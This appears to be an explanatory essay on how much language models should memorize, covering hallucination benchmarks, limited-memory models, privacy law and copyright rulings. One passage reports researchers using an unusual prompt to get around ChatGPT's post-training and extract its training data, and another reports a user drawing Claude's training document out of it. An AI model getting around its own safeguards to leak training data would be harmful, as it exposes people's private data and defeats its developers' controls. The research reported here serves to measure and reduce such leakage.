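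### Knowing the answer and knowing when to abstain

The firm Artificial Analysis measures both abilities with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that deducts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, so a model that always admits when it doesn't know has a rate of zero.

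Leading models differ widely on this measure. On one version of the firm's leaderboard, xAI's Grok 4.20 had the lowest rate, at 17%. On another version, which lists newer models, Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67% and an overall score of 43. If that score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, Fable 5.1 answered about 24% of the questions wrongly, which is nearly three quarters of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

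A model with higher accuracy does not necessarily have a lower hallucination rate. On the Artificial Analysis leaderboard with the newer models, Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, but MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. On the leaderboard where Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%, but was not among the three models with the lowest hallucination rates.

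A developer who mainly wants fewer false statements can train a model to abstain, without adding anything to its memory, which somewhat weakens the accuracy argument for memorization. But a model that declined every question would make no false statements and still fail a user who wants the date of a treaty. A model that recalls more facts can answer more questions and abstain only on the rest.

### Quoting exactly

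A nearly correct quotation can be worse than none. A reader who asks for a verse of scripture usually wants the wording of a particular translation. A lawyer who gets "may" where the statute says "shall" has the wrong law, and the sentence will still look authentic. Exact wording also matters in contract clauses, because courts may read meaning into small differences. Someone who asks for a poem by Keats wants his words, which are out of copyright.

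Exact quotation is also hard because errors accumulate. The Gettysburg Address is roughly 300 tokens long. A model that picked each token correctly 99% of the time, with independent mistakes, would recite the whole speech without an error only about 5% of the time. At 99.9%, it would succeed about 74% of the time. A model therefore needs a much stronger memory of a text to recite it than to summarize it.

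Scholarly references give a rough idea of how often models get exact wording slightly wrong, because each title, name and year has one correct form. In the tests by Smith and colleagues, the service fully verified 72% of the references from the 405-billion-weight Llama model and could not verify 13%. The remaining 15% or so fell in between, and many references of this kind are real papers with a wrong detail, such as the journal or a co-author. For the 8-billion-weight Llama model, the service fully verified 30% and could not verify 42%. References are harder to recall than famous speeches because each one appears in far fewer documents, so these figures probably overstate the errors in well-known texts, though they may be a fairer guide to errors in an obscure regulation.

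### Turning memorization up

Most methods that change how much a model memorizes reduce it. *Memory Dial* goes the other way. Its training objective combines two penalties:

L = (1 − α) × L_standard + α × L_sharpened

The standard penalty is for giving the correct next token a low probability. For the sharpened penalty, the program first divides the model's raw scores by 0.1, which makes the differences between them ten times larger. A correct token that scores slightly below a rival then incurs a heavy penalty, and training continues to raise its relative score until it is clearly ahead. The setting α runs from 0, which is ordinary training, to 1.

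To test the effect of α, the researchers repeated 50 questions from each of five benchmarks in the training data and held out another 950 from each. Raising α from 0 to 1 increased accuracy on the questions seen in training by roughly 3 to 38 percentage points, depending on the model and benchmark, and hardly changed accuracy on the held-out questions. When the small model GPT-2 was given the start of Oscar Wilde's line "We are all in the gutter", it produced nonsense at the lowest setting and completed the line correctly at the highest. The method also improved recall of text that occurred only once, although common sequences stayed easier to recall.

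The model's answers became less varied as the dial went up. The average overlap between different continuations of the same prompt rose from 0.37 to 0.53, which would suit a recitation better than a short story. The model's advantage in predicting seen text over unseen text also shrank, from 5.70 to 0.58 on the paper's scale, and the researchers read this as stronger memorization. This result is harder to interpret than the accuracy results, because one would expect a model that memorizes more to show a larger advantage.

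Memory Dial applies the same pressure to all the training text, so using it to improve a model's recall of the Gettysburg Address would also strengthen its recall of a private phone number in that text. The paper presents the method as a research tool and warns against using high settings on sensitive data. A developer who wanted a model to recite only certain texts could presumably repeat those texts in training, since repetition is known to increase verbatim recall.

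### Teaching a model its own rules

Developers already train models to recall one kind of document, the rules for their own behaviour. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) describe OpenAI's method in *Deliberative Alignment*. A model first reasons through sample requests with the relevant safety rules in its prompt. The developers then delete the rules from the prompts and train on what remains, so that the model learns to recall the rules without seeing them. In a later stage, a second model that can read the rules scores the answers.

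This method explicitly aims to make the model recall the rules, and the model is likely to pick up some of their wording because the reasoning in the examples often cites them. But the purpose is to apply the right rule to the request, and a paraphrase that kept every condition and exception would do just as well. The model needs to recall what the rules say, as with a drug dosage, but not their exact wording, as it would with a poem.

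Anthropic trains its Claude models on a long document it calls a constitution, and on examples generated from it. Much of the document explains the reasons behind the behaviour Anthropic wants, and the company's stated aim is for Claude to understand those reasons and exercise judgement. Reciting the text is not the goal, but in late 2025 a user, Richard Weiss, got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce much of an earlier version. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had trained Claude on such a document, and said that most of the reproductions were faithful though not always exact. Training a model to understand a text closely may therefore also enable it to recite the text.

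### Keeping facts outside the weights

The reply is that a model does not need to remember what it can look up. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the prompt, and the model uses them to answer. This suits quotation particularly well because the model can copy the current version of a statute from an official source and link to it, whereas its memory may hold outdated wording. Retrieval also avoids the limit that Guo and Li describe, because the facts don't have to take up space in the weights.

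*Memory Decoder at Scale* (2026) points out that a model that looks up facts has to process the retrieved passages as extra text, and that methods which search for similar training examples at each step need a lot of storage and computation. Ordinary retrieval also doesn't remove anything the model memorized in pretraining, so an assistant with a search tool can still recite a phone number from its weights.

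Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, tried to keep specific facts out of a model's weights from the start of training. Such systems are now usually called limited memory language models. A model trained on a sentence that gives Napoleon's date and place of birth, for example, should learn that people have birth dates and how such sentences are worded, but it can look up the date itself in a database.

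1. An annotating model goes through the training text, marks specific facts and stores each one in a database as an entity, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, birth date, 15 August 1769. It also inserts a lookup request into the text before the value.
2. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the text and the lookup requests, but the training penalty skips the values. The model therefore gets no reward for memorizing them.
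3. When the finished model writes a lookup request, a program finds the closest match in the database and inserts the value, and the model continues from there.

The researchers built a database of 54.6 million facts from Wikipedia. With it, their model with 382 million weights scored 31.9% on FactScore, which checks the claims in short biographies. A model of the same size trained on the same text in the usual way scored 14.0%, and the much larger Llama 2 7B scored 34.0%. Without the database, the new model's score fell to 12.8%. Tests of general language understanding showed no loss.

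Many facts do not fit the fixed format of an entity, a relation and a value. *Co-LMLM* (Yair Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with short passages of free text. The model outputs a marker instead of writing out a request in words, and the program uses the model's internal state at that point to find the best match. The table gives percentage scores for their model with 360 million weights, with and without access to the stored facts, and for an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same text.

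| Test | Ordinary model | Co-LMLM | Co-LMLM, lookup off |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general trivia) | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |
| PopQA (mostly obscure subjects) | 18.9 | 50.6 | 17.3 |
| SimpleQA Verified (hard factual questions) | 1.3 | 21.7 | 0.5 |
| T-REx (completing a factual statement) | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
| FactScore (biographies) | 11.9 | 33.3 | 16.2 |

The gains are largest where small models usually do worst. The drop with lookup turned off shows that much of the factual knowledge had moved out of the weights, though not all of it, as the model still completed a third of the T-REx statements from memory or by educated guess. The researchers note that their tiny model scored higher on SimpleQA Verified than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did on the public leaderboard. That benchmark measures recall from memory, so the comparison is between a model that could look up answers and one that had to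 remember them.

External storage also makes facts easier to change. Zhao and colleagues deleted the database entries for a group of invented authors, and their model then behaved much like one that had never read about those authors, with no loss of performance elsewhere. In *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026), new facts added to an external store take effect without retraining, and the model falls back on its own prediction when a check rejects the retrieved answer.

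Some related designs separate memory from the rest of the model but still train it. *Memory Decoder at Scale* pairs a language model with a second network that serves as its memory, and reports that small language models with large memories did best. In *Mixture of Chapters*, Tibrewal, Saha and colleagues (2026) added a bank of learned memory entries to a small model. When they trained it further to follow instructions, its accuracy on ARC-Challenge science questions fell by 2.7 points, compared with 6.7 for an ordinary model that used the same amount of computation. These designs may help a model retain facts, but they still store the facts in trained weights, so nobody can read or delete them one at a time.

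### The proposal for a small "cognitive core"

In 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, took the idea further by proposing a "cognitive core", a model with perhaps a few billion weights that gives up as much encyclopedic knowledge as possible in exchange for ability. Such a model would not store the date William the Conqueror's reign ended, but it would recognize the name and look up the date. Karpathy has also argued that a good memory can limit models, because they rely on memorized text when they should reason.

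Some evidence suggests that reasoning needs less stored knowledge than large models carry. *HRM-Text* (2026) describes a compact model that did well on the mathematics benchmarks MATH and GSM8K without the trillions of words of pretraining text that usually give a model its broad factual knowledge. The paper suggests pairing a reasoning core of this kind with an external store of facts, but does not build that system. Mathematics may also be the most favourable case, because a problem often contains most of the information needed to solve it, while a question about medicine or history usually doesn't.

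### What a model has to know to look things up

A model with a search tool still has to use it when needed. When Yair Feldman and colleagues forced Co-LMLM to make a lookup before answering, its scores rose by up to 9.3 points, so it had often failed to search when it should have. The model also has to find the right entry. Most of Co-LMLM's mistakes on PopQA came from retrieving the wrong fact, and it rarely misused a right one. A larger model that stores more in its weights can also score higher on common knowledge. SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion weights and far more training text, scored 45.1% on TriviaQA without any lookup, against Co-LMLM's 36.9%.

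Using retrieved text takes knowledge too. Zhao and colleagues found that small models with ordinary retrieval often struggled to use the passages and got distracted by irrelevant ones. Suppose a web page misprints the year of the Peace of Westphalia as 1684. A model can spot the mistake and check another source if it has learned roughly when the Thirty Years' War ended. With no history in its weights, it will repeat the mistake. Calderon and colleagues add that stored knowledge makes a model faster and more fluent, and lets it combine facts from different subjects without searching for each one. If a search finds nothing, the model must still either admit ignorance or guess, and its incentives are the same as before. Kalai and colleagues say that their analysis covers models that can search.

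Even Karpathy's proposal requires a model to store some knowledge, because it can't recognize the name William the Conqueror without having stored something about him. The disagreement is therefore about how much a model should know, and the experiments so far don't settle it. The limited memory models have a few hundred million weights, and nobody has shown that the approach keeps its advantage at the size of a leading commercial model.

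The case for memorization is stronger for broad background knowledge than for exact wording. To quote a statute, a model with a search tool needs background knowledge of which statutes exist, where to find official texts and how to recognize the right passage, but it can copy the words. It can also copy the Gettysburg Address, whereas a model on an offline phone would have to recite the speech from memory or decline.

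## The view that personal information should not be recallable

Disclosing a private person's phone number can do harm even if the number is not secret. People often share private information and rely on the recipient to understand who else may hear it. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Hannah Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) argues that a model violates privacy when it takes information out of the setting in which people shared it. On this view, a model may violate privacy by repeating a phone number that appears on a public web page.

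### Why the setting matters

The argument draws on Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. Under this theory, whether a disclosure is acceptable depends on who the information is about, who passes it on, who receives it, what kind of information it is and on what terms it was shared. A change in any of these can turn an acceptable disclosure into a violation. For example, a crisis counsellor who learns that a caller is in danger may tell the emergency services but not the caller's employer.

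A head of state's birthday appears in official biographies and newspapers, so a model that gives the date to a stranger is sharing it with much the same audience. Someone who puts a phone number on a poster about a lost cat wants calls from neighbours who have seen it. If a model gives that number to anyone who types the person's name, both the audience and the purpose have changed. Birthdays can still be misused, since banks use them to check identity.

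Hannah Brown and colleagues describe a real case in which researchers extracted a name, address and phone number from a language model. A software developer had posted them as contact details on the code-sharing site GitHub. Other text is online against the wishes of the people it describes, because someone leaked it or posted it to harass them. A model trained on a post can also repeat it after the person who wrote it has deleted it.

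Asking each writer for permission would not solve this, because people write about each other. In the emails of the energy company Enron, which became a public research dataset, an employee emails his wife's social security number to a colleague to arrange insurance. She did not write the email, so she would not have been asked. Hannah Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train general models only on text that people explicitly meant for the public, and adapt a model to private data only for the user who owns the data. They admit that it is hard to tell which text qualifies.

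People can respect a friend's privacy without forgetting the friend's secrets, because they can judge when to keep quiet. Language models were poor at such judgements in 2022 and have improved a great deal since. But a model that has memorized a phone number still has it in its weights even when it declines to reveal it, so many defenders of privacy want the information to be absent, or at least impossible to recall.

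### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, so the birthday and the phone number are both personal data, even if they are public. A company needs a legal basis to use such data, and developers who train on web pages often rely on "legitimate interests". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to keep national regulators consistent, explains how this basis applies to AI in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The company must have a lawful and real interest, such as building a chatbot, and no less intrusive way to pursue it. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's interest.

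The argument about settings can be made at that last step. According to the EDPB, regulators may consider whether the data were public, which site they came from, what privacy settings that site offered, and whether people knew their data were online.

Personal data must also be accurate, and people have the right to see data about them, have errors corrected, object to its use and, under certain conditions, have it erased. These rights are easy to apply to a database, where an employee can find the right row and change it, but a model has no such row. The EDPB therefore suggests extra safeguards. Developers could wait between collecting data and training on it, to give people time to object, or replace real names and email addresses with fake ones. They could also let people report a prompt that produces their data, then reproduce the problem and try to make the model unlearn the data.

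If a developer trained a model unlawfully, a regulator can fine the developer or order it to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If erasing only that part is impossible, the regulator may order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, provided this is proportionate.

### When a model counts as anonymous

GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so if a model counts as anonymous, its developer has no duty under GDPR to correct or erase what the weights contain. Ireland's data protection regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous. The EDPB said it does not, because personal data can remain "absorbed" in the weights even when they contain no readable record of it. Regulators therefore have to decide case by case.

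A model passes the test only if, for every person whose data went into training, there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data directly from the model or that a user could obtain it through prompts, deliberately or by accident. Regulators must consider all the means anyone is reasonably likely to use.

A model fails this standard if it exposes even one person's information, however low its average rate of leakage. An output filter can reduce the risk from prompts but does not prevent direct extraction from the weights. The EDPB expects tougher testing for a publicly available model than for one that only a company's employees can use, and it warns that passing a test against known attacks shows resistance only to those attacks.

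The EDPB also says that a model designed to answer questions about specific people with personal data from its training cannot be anonymous. A general chatbot that knows the birthdays of heads of state would probably not count as anonymous for this reason, although its users want such recall. A model that is not anonymous can still be legal, but its developer needs a legal basis and has to respect people's rights. If a developer trained a model unlawfully but then made it anonymous, GDPR would no longer apply to the model's operation.

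A later judgment may complicate the test. In *EDPS v SRB*, the EU's Court of Justice considered data that an EU banking agency had sent to the consultancy Deloitte after replacing the identifying details with codes. The law firm Lewis Silkin explains in *It's nothing personal* (2025) that such data can be anonymous for a recipient who cannot identify anyone, even though the sender can. Although the case did not concern AI, a developer might argue by analogy that its weights are personal data for an expert who can extract names from them but not for a customer who cannot. The argument would not help with a model that outputs a name and a phone number together, because every recipient can then identify the person.

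### Rulings and regulators since 2024

In 2025 a court in Cologne refused a consumer group's urgent request to stop Meta from training AI on public posts. GDPR gives extra protection to data about matters such as health, religion and sexual orientation, except data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. According to the law firm Freshfields (2025), the court held that this exception covers such details when users put them in a public profile or comment. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that a post has an intended audience. Thomas Fuchs, Hamburg's data protection commissioner, told Computer Weekly that a full hearing could still end differently, but that the ruling gave European companies a "green light" to train on public posts.

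Italy's regulator had gone further in November 2024, when it fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the fine as the only final decision that any European regulator had made about ChatGPT's launch period. The Court of Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026. The law firm ADVANT Nctm explains in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) that the court ruled only on jurisdiction, not on whether the training was lawful. It held that the Italian regulator lost its authority over the case once OpenAI had a recognized base in Ireland. The legal commentary *Establish, Then Escape?* finds this reasoning unpersuasive.

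Regulators have achieved more through pressure than through fines. Within weeks of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI introduced a privacy notice, an age check and a way to opt out of training, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. In 2024 the Irish regulator got Meta to pause its training plans for nearly a year, and X agreed to stop using Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot Grok. In December 2026 the regulator announced that several large technology companies had committed not to train models on private communications in Europe, such as emails and direct messages, according to Telecompaper.

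EU lawmakers may loosen the rules. In *Artificial intelligence data 'land grab' looms amid proposed digital changes* (The Irish Times, 2026), the privacy campaigner Max Schrems warns that new EU proposals would let AI companies use everything people have ever entered into digital systems.

### False statements about real people

A model can also wrong people by stating falsehoods about them. In April 2024 noyb, the campaign group that Schrems founded, complained that ChatGPT gave the wrong birth date for a public figure. Schrems confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was that person. OpenAI replied that it could block the date for certain prompts but could not correct it. The Austrian regulator found that it could not decide the case alone, and the case moved to Ireland. noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, still listed the case as pending 19 months after the complaint.

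The second complaint concerned a much more damaging error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year sentence. The story was false, but the answer correctly gave the number and sex of his children and his home town, according to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025). These details made the story more believable and tied it to him. OpenAI has since made ChatGPT search the web when users ask about a person, and it no longer repeats the accusation.

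noyb argues that this is not enough, because GDPR applies to data a company holds internally as well as to data it shows to users, and the false information may remain in the system. The EDPB's opinion gives this some support, since it counts inaccurate, statistically inferred information about a person as personal data that someone might obtain from a model. But there may be no stored accusation to delete. The model probably never read that Holmen was a murderer and may have composed the story from patterns in crime reports, together with a few facts it had learned or guessed.

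Making the model forget more would not reliably prevent such errors, because a model that has forgotten Schrems's birth date may invent one, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's. A model can satisfy the accuracy requirement either by recalling the right date or by saying that it doesn't know. Correct recall seems better for a public figure, but for someone like Holmen, the privacy argument favours having the model say it has no information.

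### How much personal data models leak

Most of the detailed evidence comes from older models whose training data researchers could inspect. Besides the contact details from GitHub, Hannah Brown and colleagues cite an experiment on models trained on clinical notes. More than 4% of the generated sentences that contained a patient's name also contained one of that patient's true medical conditions. The figure is hard to interpret without a control, because a model that names common conditions at random will sometimes be right.

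Satvaty and colleagues describe a study in which researchers used carefully designed prompts to extract personal details from Meta's OPT models. The prompts extracted email addresses and phone numbers more often than postal addresses. Another study they cite tested whether a model given some of the names and details in a training document would supply the rest. This kind of recall depended on the same three factors as verbatim recall.

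Private details often appear only once in the training data, so it matters whether a model can recall text that occurs there only once. In *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025), Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine tested a version of GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion weights on 1,000 passages that each occurred once in its training data. They used the standard 50-token test, but had the model generate 20 continuations of each prompt and picked the one to which it assigned the highest probability. With the best settings, the chosen continuation exactly matched the original text for 50.7% of the passages.

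This shows that a model can memorize a passage from a single occurrence, but 50.7% is not a typical rate. The passages came from a benchmark made for extraction research, and they were general text, not personal records. When Carlini and colleagues sampled the same collection uniformly, a larger GPT-Neo model reproduced only 7% of the passages, even with far longer prompts.

Further training can make a model able to recall personal data that the original model had never seen, for instance when a hospital adapts an open model to its own records. Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, studied this risk by training Llama 2 for three passes over medical texts about the side effects of drugs. One text reports two cases of serotonin syndrome in patients who took metoclopramide with an antidepressant. Savine used a common method that saves computation by freezing the original weights and training small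 additional matrices. The adapted model was more likely to complete a text from its first half when the text was more predictable to it. Larger matrices increased memorization, though the effect levelled off, and memorization also depended on which part of the network the matrices modified. Because the texts were medical case reports rather than confidential files, the experiment shows how a model comes to memorize such details but not how often hospitals' models leak them.

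Recall can also return after a developer has apparently suppressed it. Al Sahili and colleagues cite work in which researchers used an unusual prompt to get around ChatGPT's post-training and extract more of its training data.

None of these studies gives a leakage rate for the leading models of 2026. Those models are far larger, which tends to increase recall, but their developers may also have filtered the training data more carefully. Outsiders usually can't search that data to check.

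### Predictable or already public

Sceptics object that much of what researchers count as leakage reveals very little. If a company's email addresses all follow the form firstname.lastname, a model can work out an employee's address without having seen it. Models can also guess common phrases and some strings of numbers, as GPT-2 did in the 2022 extraction tests.

Tests of whether a particular text was in the training data also have a poor record. Al Sahili and colleagues cite one evaluation in which such tests often did little better than random guessing. Another found that some apparent successes came from other differences, such as dates, between the texts that were in the training data and those that weren't. A simple word-counting program could tell the two sets apart without using the language model.

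These objections are good reasons to use controls, but they do not explain away every leak. A measure that Savine describes, called exposure, separates guesses from memories quite well. Researchers insert a random secret *r* into the training data and rank every possible secret in the set *R* by how probable the trained model finds it:

exposure(r) = log₂|R| − log₂ rank(r)

There are 10 million possible seven-digit phone numbers. If the true one ranks first, its exposure is about 23 bits. A number the model has never seen will typically rank near the middle, which gives an exposure of about 1 bit. A correct phone number is therefore strong evidence of memorization, unless the prompt contained it. An email address with only four plausible forms has an exposure of at most 2 bits, so a correct answer is weak evidence.

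A predictable answer can still harm someone. A correct email address is just as useful to a stalker if the model guessed it as if the model memorized it. But if the model guessed it, deleting the address from the training data would not help, and the developer would have to change how the model responds.

The sceptics also argue that extracted details are often already on the web, where anyone could search for them. This is convincing for the head of state's birthday, and a leakage count that includes such facts overstates the harm. The argument is weaker for the developer on GitHub. Hannah Brown and colleagues argue that a model can make public data searchable in ways nobody intended. If the developer takes down the page, it will eventually drop out of search results, but a model that has already learned the details will not change.

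### Why rewording the training text does not help

Training a model on paraphrases instead of the original text can reduce verbatim recall. This may help with a novel, but a faithful paraphrase of a sentence that gives John Smith's phone number must still contain his name and the number, and a model can learn the link between them from any wording. Several different paraphrases might even strengthen the link, because it would be the one thing they had in common.

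Removing duplicates has a similar weakness. Hannah Brown and colleagues give the example of the Panama Papers, leaked documents about offshore companies that some 300 journalists discussed in secret for a year. A model trained on the journalists' emails could have learned the names of suspects from thousands of messages, no two alike. Differential privacy has the same problem if it limits each writer's influence separately, because many writers may mention the same secret.

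To protect John Smith, a developer has to remove the number, replace it or break its link to his name. Software can do this fairly well for numbers in a standard format, but it may miss a number spelled out in words. Information without a fixed format is even harder to filter. Hannah Brown and colleagues imagine that Alice tells Bob about her divorce. A filter might delete her message but leave Bob's reply, in which he asks who will get custody of the children.

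## The view that models should not reproduce copyrighted text

Rights holders object when a model reproduces an author's expression or something close to it. Copyright covers expression, which means the wording and sometimes the characters and the details of the plot. It doesn't cover facts, so a model may freely state a treaty's date. A paraphrase leaves out most of what copyright protects, although it can reveal a phone number as easily as the original sentence can.

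Much exact recall is lawful too. Anyone may recite texts in the public domain, such as the Gettysburg Address, and nobody owns the text of American statutes. A reviewer may quote a few lines of a new novel to discuss them. European law has an exception for quotation, and American law usually treats it as fair use.

Fair use is a general defence to copyright infringement in American law. Courts consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the market for the original. A use that serves a new purpose, which courts call "transformative", is more likely to qualify. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), an appeals court accepted Google's scanning of entire books because the public got a search tool and short snippets, which don't replace the books. The European Union has narrower exceptions. One lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works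 for text and data mining (the automated analysis of text to find patterns) unless the owner has opted out.

### Whether the model itself is a copy

A developer copies a novel when it assembles the training data, and the finished model may reproduce passages in its answers. Developers concede the first kind of copying and defend it as fair use, and a court can judge the second by comparing an answer with the book. It is harder to decide whether the weights of a model that has memorized the novel are themselves a copy. If they are, the developer infringes even if no user ever sees a line of the book, unless a defence applies, and anyone who downloads the weights makes another copy. If they aren't, the developer can leave the text in the weights as long as users don't receive it.

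The New York Times took the first view when it sued Microsoft and OpenAI. In its complaint, which Authors Alliance's *On Memorization* quotes, the Times alleged that GPT-4 could recite large portions of its articles and that each model "embodies many unauthorized copies or derivatives" of its work. It asked the court to order the models destroyed.

People who share this view point out that a copy doesn't have to be readable by eye. A film on a disk is stored as ones and zeros, and a JPEG file is a copy of a photograph even though it discards some detail. Cooper and Grimmelmann therefore hold that a model that has memorized a work is a copy of it. The US Copyright Office has also said that anything contained in a model's weights is a fixed copy, though Lemley and Cooper note that it cited no case for this.

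Critics reply that a model is nothing like a file. A commentary on the law publisher Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* stresses that nobody can open a set of weights and read a song. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) compares extraction to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan. The scan may contain information about what the person saw, but another program must infer a recognizable image from it. Lemley and Cooper answer that extraction involves no other program because the model itself generates the text, and that a properly controlled test rules out the prompt as the source.

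That answer seems right about where the text comes from, but it doesn't settle whether the law should call the weights a copy. Okoń writes in *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law* that most German and international scholars think it should. A minority, including Matthias Leistner and Lucie Antoine, disagree because nobody can identify a particular work within the weights.

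### The Munich judgments

Rights holders won their strongest victory so far in Germany. GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI over nine well-known German songs. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports that ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in response to simple queries. OpenAI argued that its models don't store specific training texts and that users are responsible for what their prompts produce.

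The court ruled for GEMA on 11 November 2025. It found the lyrics "reproducibly contained" in the models behind ChatGPT 4 and 4o, and held that this was a reproduction separate from those in the answers. The text-and-data-mining exception did not protect OpenAI from liability. According to the law firm De Bandt's *GEMA vs. OpenAI*, the court held that the exception may cover training, but only where training does not result in the memorization of protected works.

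The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany. It acknowledged that developers cannot easily remove text from a trained model but still held them responsible for preventing further infringements. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that developers might comply through output filters, licences and retraining. But by the court's reasoning, a filter would stop the infringing answers and leave the infringing copy in the weights.

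The judgment is not final. The case tracker in Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists an appeal as pending before Munich's Higher Regional Court. The appeal will probably focus on whether memorization is reproduction, according to MLex's *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization' question*.

The same regional court went further on 31 July 2026, when it ruled for GEMA against Suno, a company whose model generates music. Suno argued that its model was too small to hold its training data. The court replied that GEMA had only claimed that the model stored six particular songs. It also held that a model can memorize a song without keeping an exact copy. Conventus Law explains that, under this ruling, it matters which parts of a work the model takes over, not how much. The first judgment had described the lyrics as taken over completely.

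The court compared Suno's model to JPEG and MP3 files. After some 30 pages on American fair use, it found that Suno's copying of the songs in the United States was also infringement, according to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026). Suno had got the songs from YouTube by bypassing download restrictions.

### Why the English ruling came out the other way

A week before the first Munich judgment, the High Court in London ruled on Getty Images' lawsuit against Stability AI over the use of Getty's photographs. The judge held that the weights of Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image-generating model, had "never contained or stored an infringing copy" (quoted in Sookman, 2025, *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*).

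The English and Munich courts heard different arguments and evidence, so their rulings conflict less directly than they appear to. By the time of the trial, Getty accepted that it had no evidence of training in the United Kingdom, so it dropped its claims about training. It also dropped its claims about outputs, leaving a claim that Stability AI had imported an "infringing copy", meaning the model. According to William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy because making it had involved copying Getty's photographs, not because the model stored them. The law firm Grünecker's *AI and Copyright Law* adds that Getty seems to have been unable to show nearly identical outputs, whereas GEMA could show the lyrics.

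The English ruling therefore rejects the idea that a model is a copy of everything used to train it. It gives much less guidance on a model that can recite a particular work on request. The Munich court did not need to rely on that idea, because it found that the models had memorized the nine lyrics. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026.

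### How American courts have treated outputs

No American court has decided whether a model that has memorized a work is a copy of it. Judges have rejected the broader claim that a model is an adaptation, or "derivative work", of everything in its training data. Judge Vince Chhabria called that claim "nonsensical" in *Kadrey v. Meta* in 2023. The main American rulings are about fair use and treat what models output as important evidence.

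In June 2025, two federal judges in California held that training language models on books was fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup assumed that the models had retained compressed copies of the authors' books. He still ruled for Anthropic on training, partly because the authors did not claim that any infringing text had reached users, and he said the case would have been different if it had. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta. The evidence showed that Llama models would produce no more than about 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books, even with prompts designed to extract the text.

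That evidence depended on who sued. Lemley and Cooper later got Llama 3.1 70B to generate nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel. The same procedure failed to reproduce *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the plaintiff the case is named after. A suit by J. K. Rowling might have produced a very different record.

Chhabria also suggested an argument he called market dilution, which is that a model might flood the market with competing books and so reduce sales of the originals. He thought it could win, but the plaintiffs had offered almost no evidence for it. If higher courts accept it, a developer could lose even if its model never repeated a sentence from its training data. Lemley and Cooper say that existing cases flatly reject the theory, while the Copyright Office supports it.

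An AI company can lose a fair use defense even when its product does not show users the copyrighted text it was trained on. Ross Intelligence trained a legal search tool on summaries of court decisions written for Westlaw, a research service owned by Thomson Reuters. The tool directed lawyers to judicial opinions without showing them the summaries. A trial judge still rejected fair use, primarily because Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw. In September 2026 the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit also held that the use was not fair. The appeals court distinguished the tool from generative AI, according to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), so the ruling does not decide the cases against chatbot developers.

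### The New York cases against OpenAI

The most important of those cases are in New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is handling the combined suits by newspapers and authors against OpenAI and Microsoft. In 2025 he refused to dismiss claims that some of the models' outputs, including a detailed summary of George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones*, were too similar to the plaintiffs' works. A long summary that closely follows a novel's plot may therefore take protected expression, even if it doesn't reproduce the novel's text.

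OpenAI and Microsoft have since asked Stein to rule for them without a trial. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, opposed them in an October 2026 brief. It argues that training does not serve a transformative purpose, and that even a transformative purpose would not decide fair use. It also argues that training harms a real market, because AI companies already pay for content through deals such as the New York Times's licensing agreement with Amazon and Universal Music's partnership with Stability AI. It says the knowing use of pirated material should weigh heavily against fair use. These arguments concern the developer's conduct and the market for training data, so they would apply even to a model that had memorized nothing.

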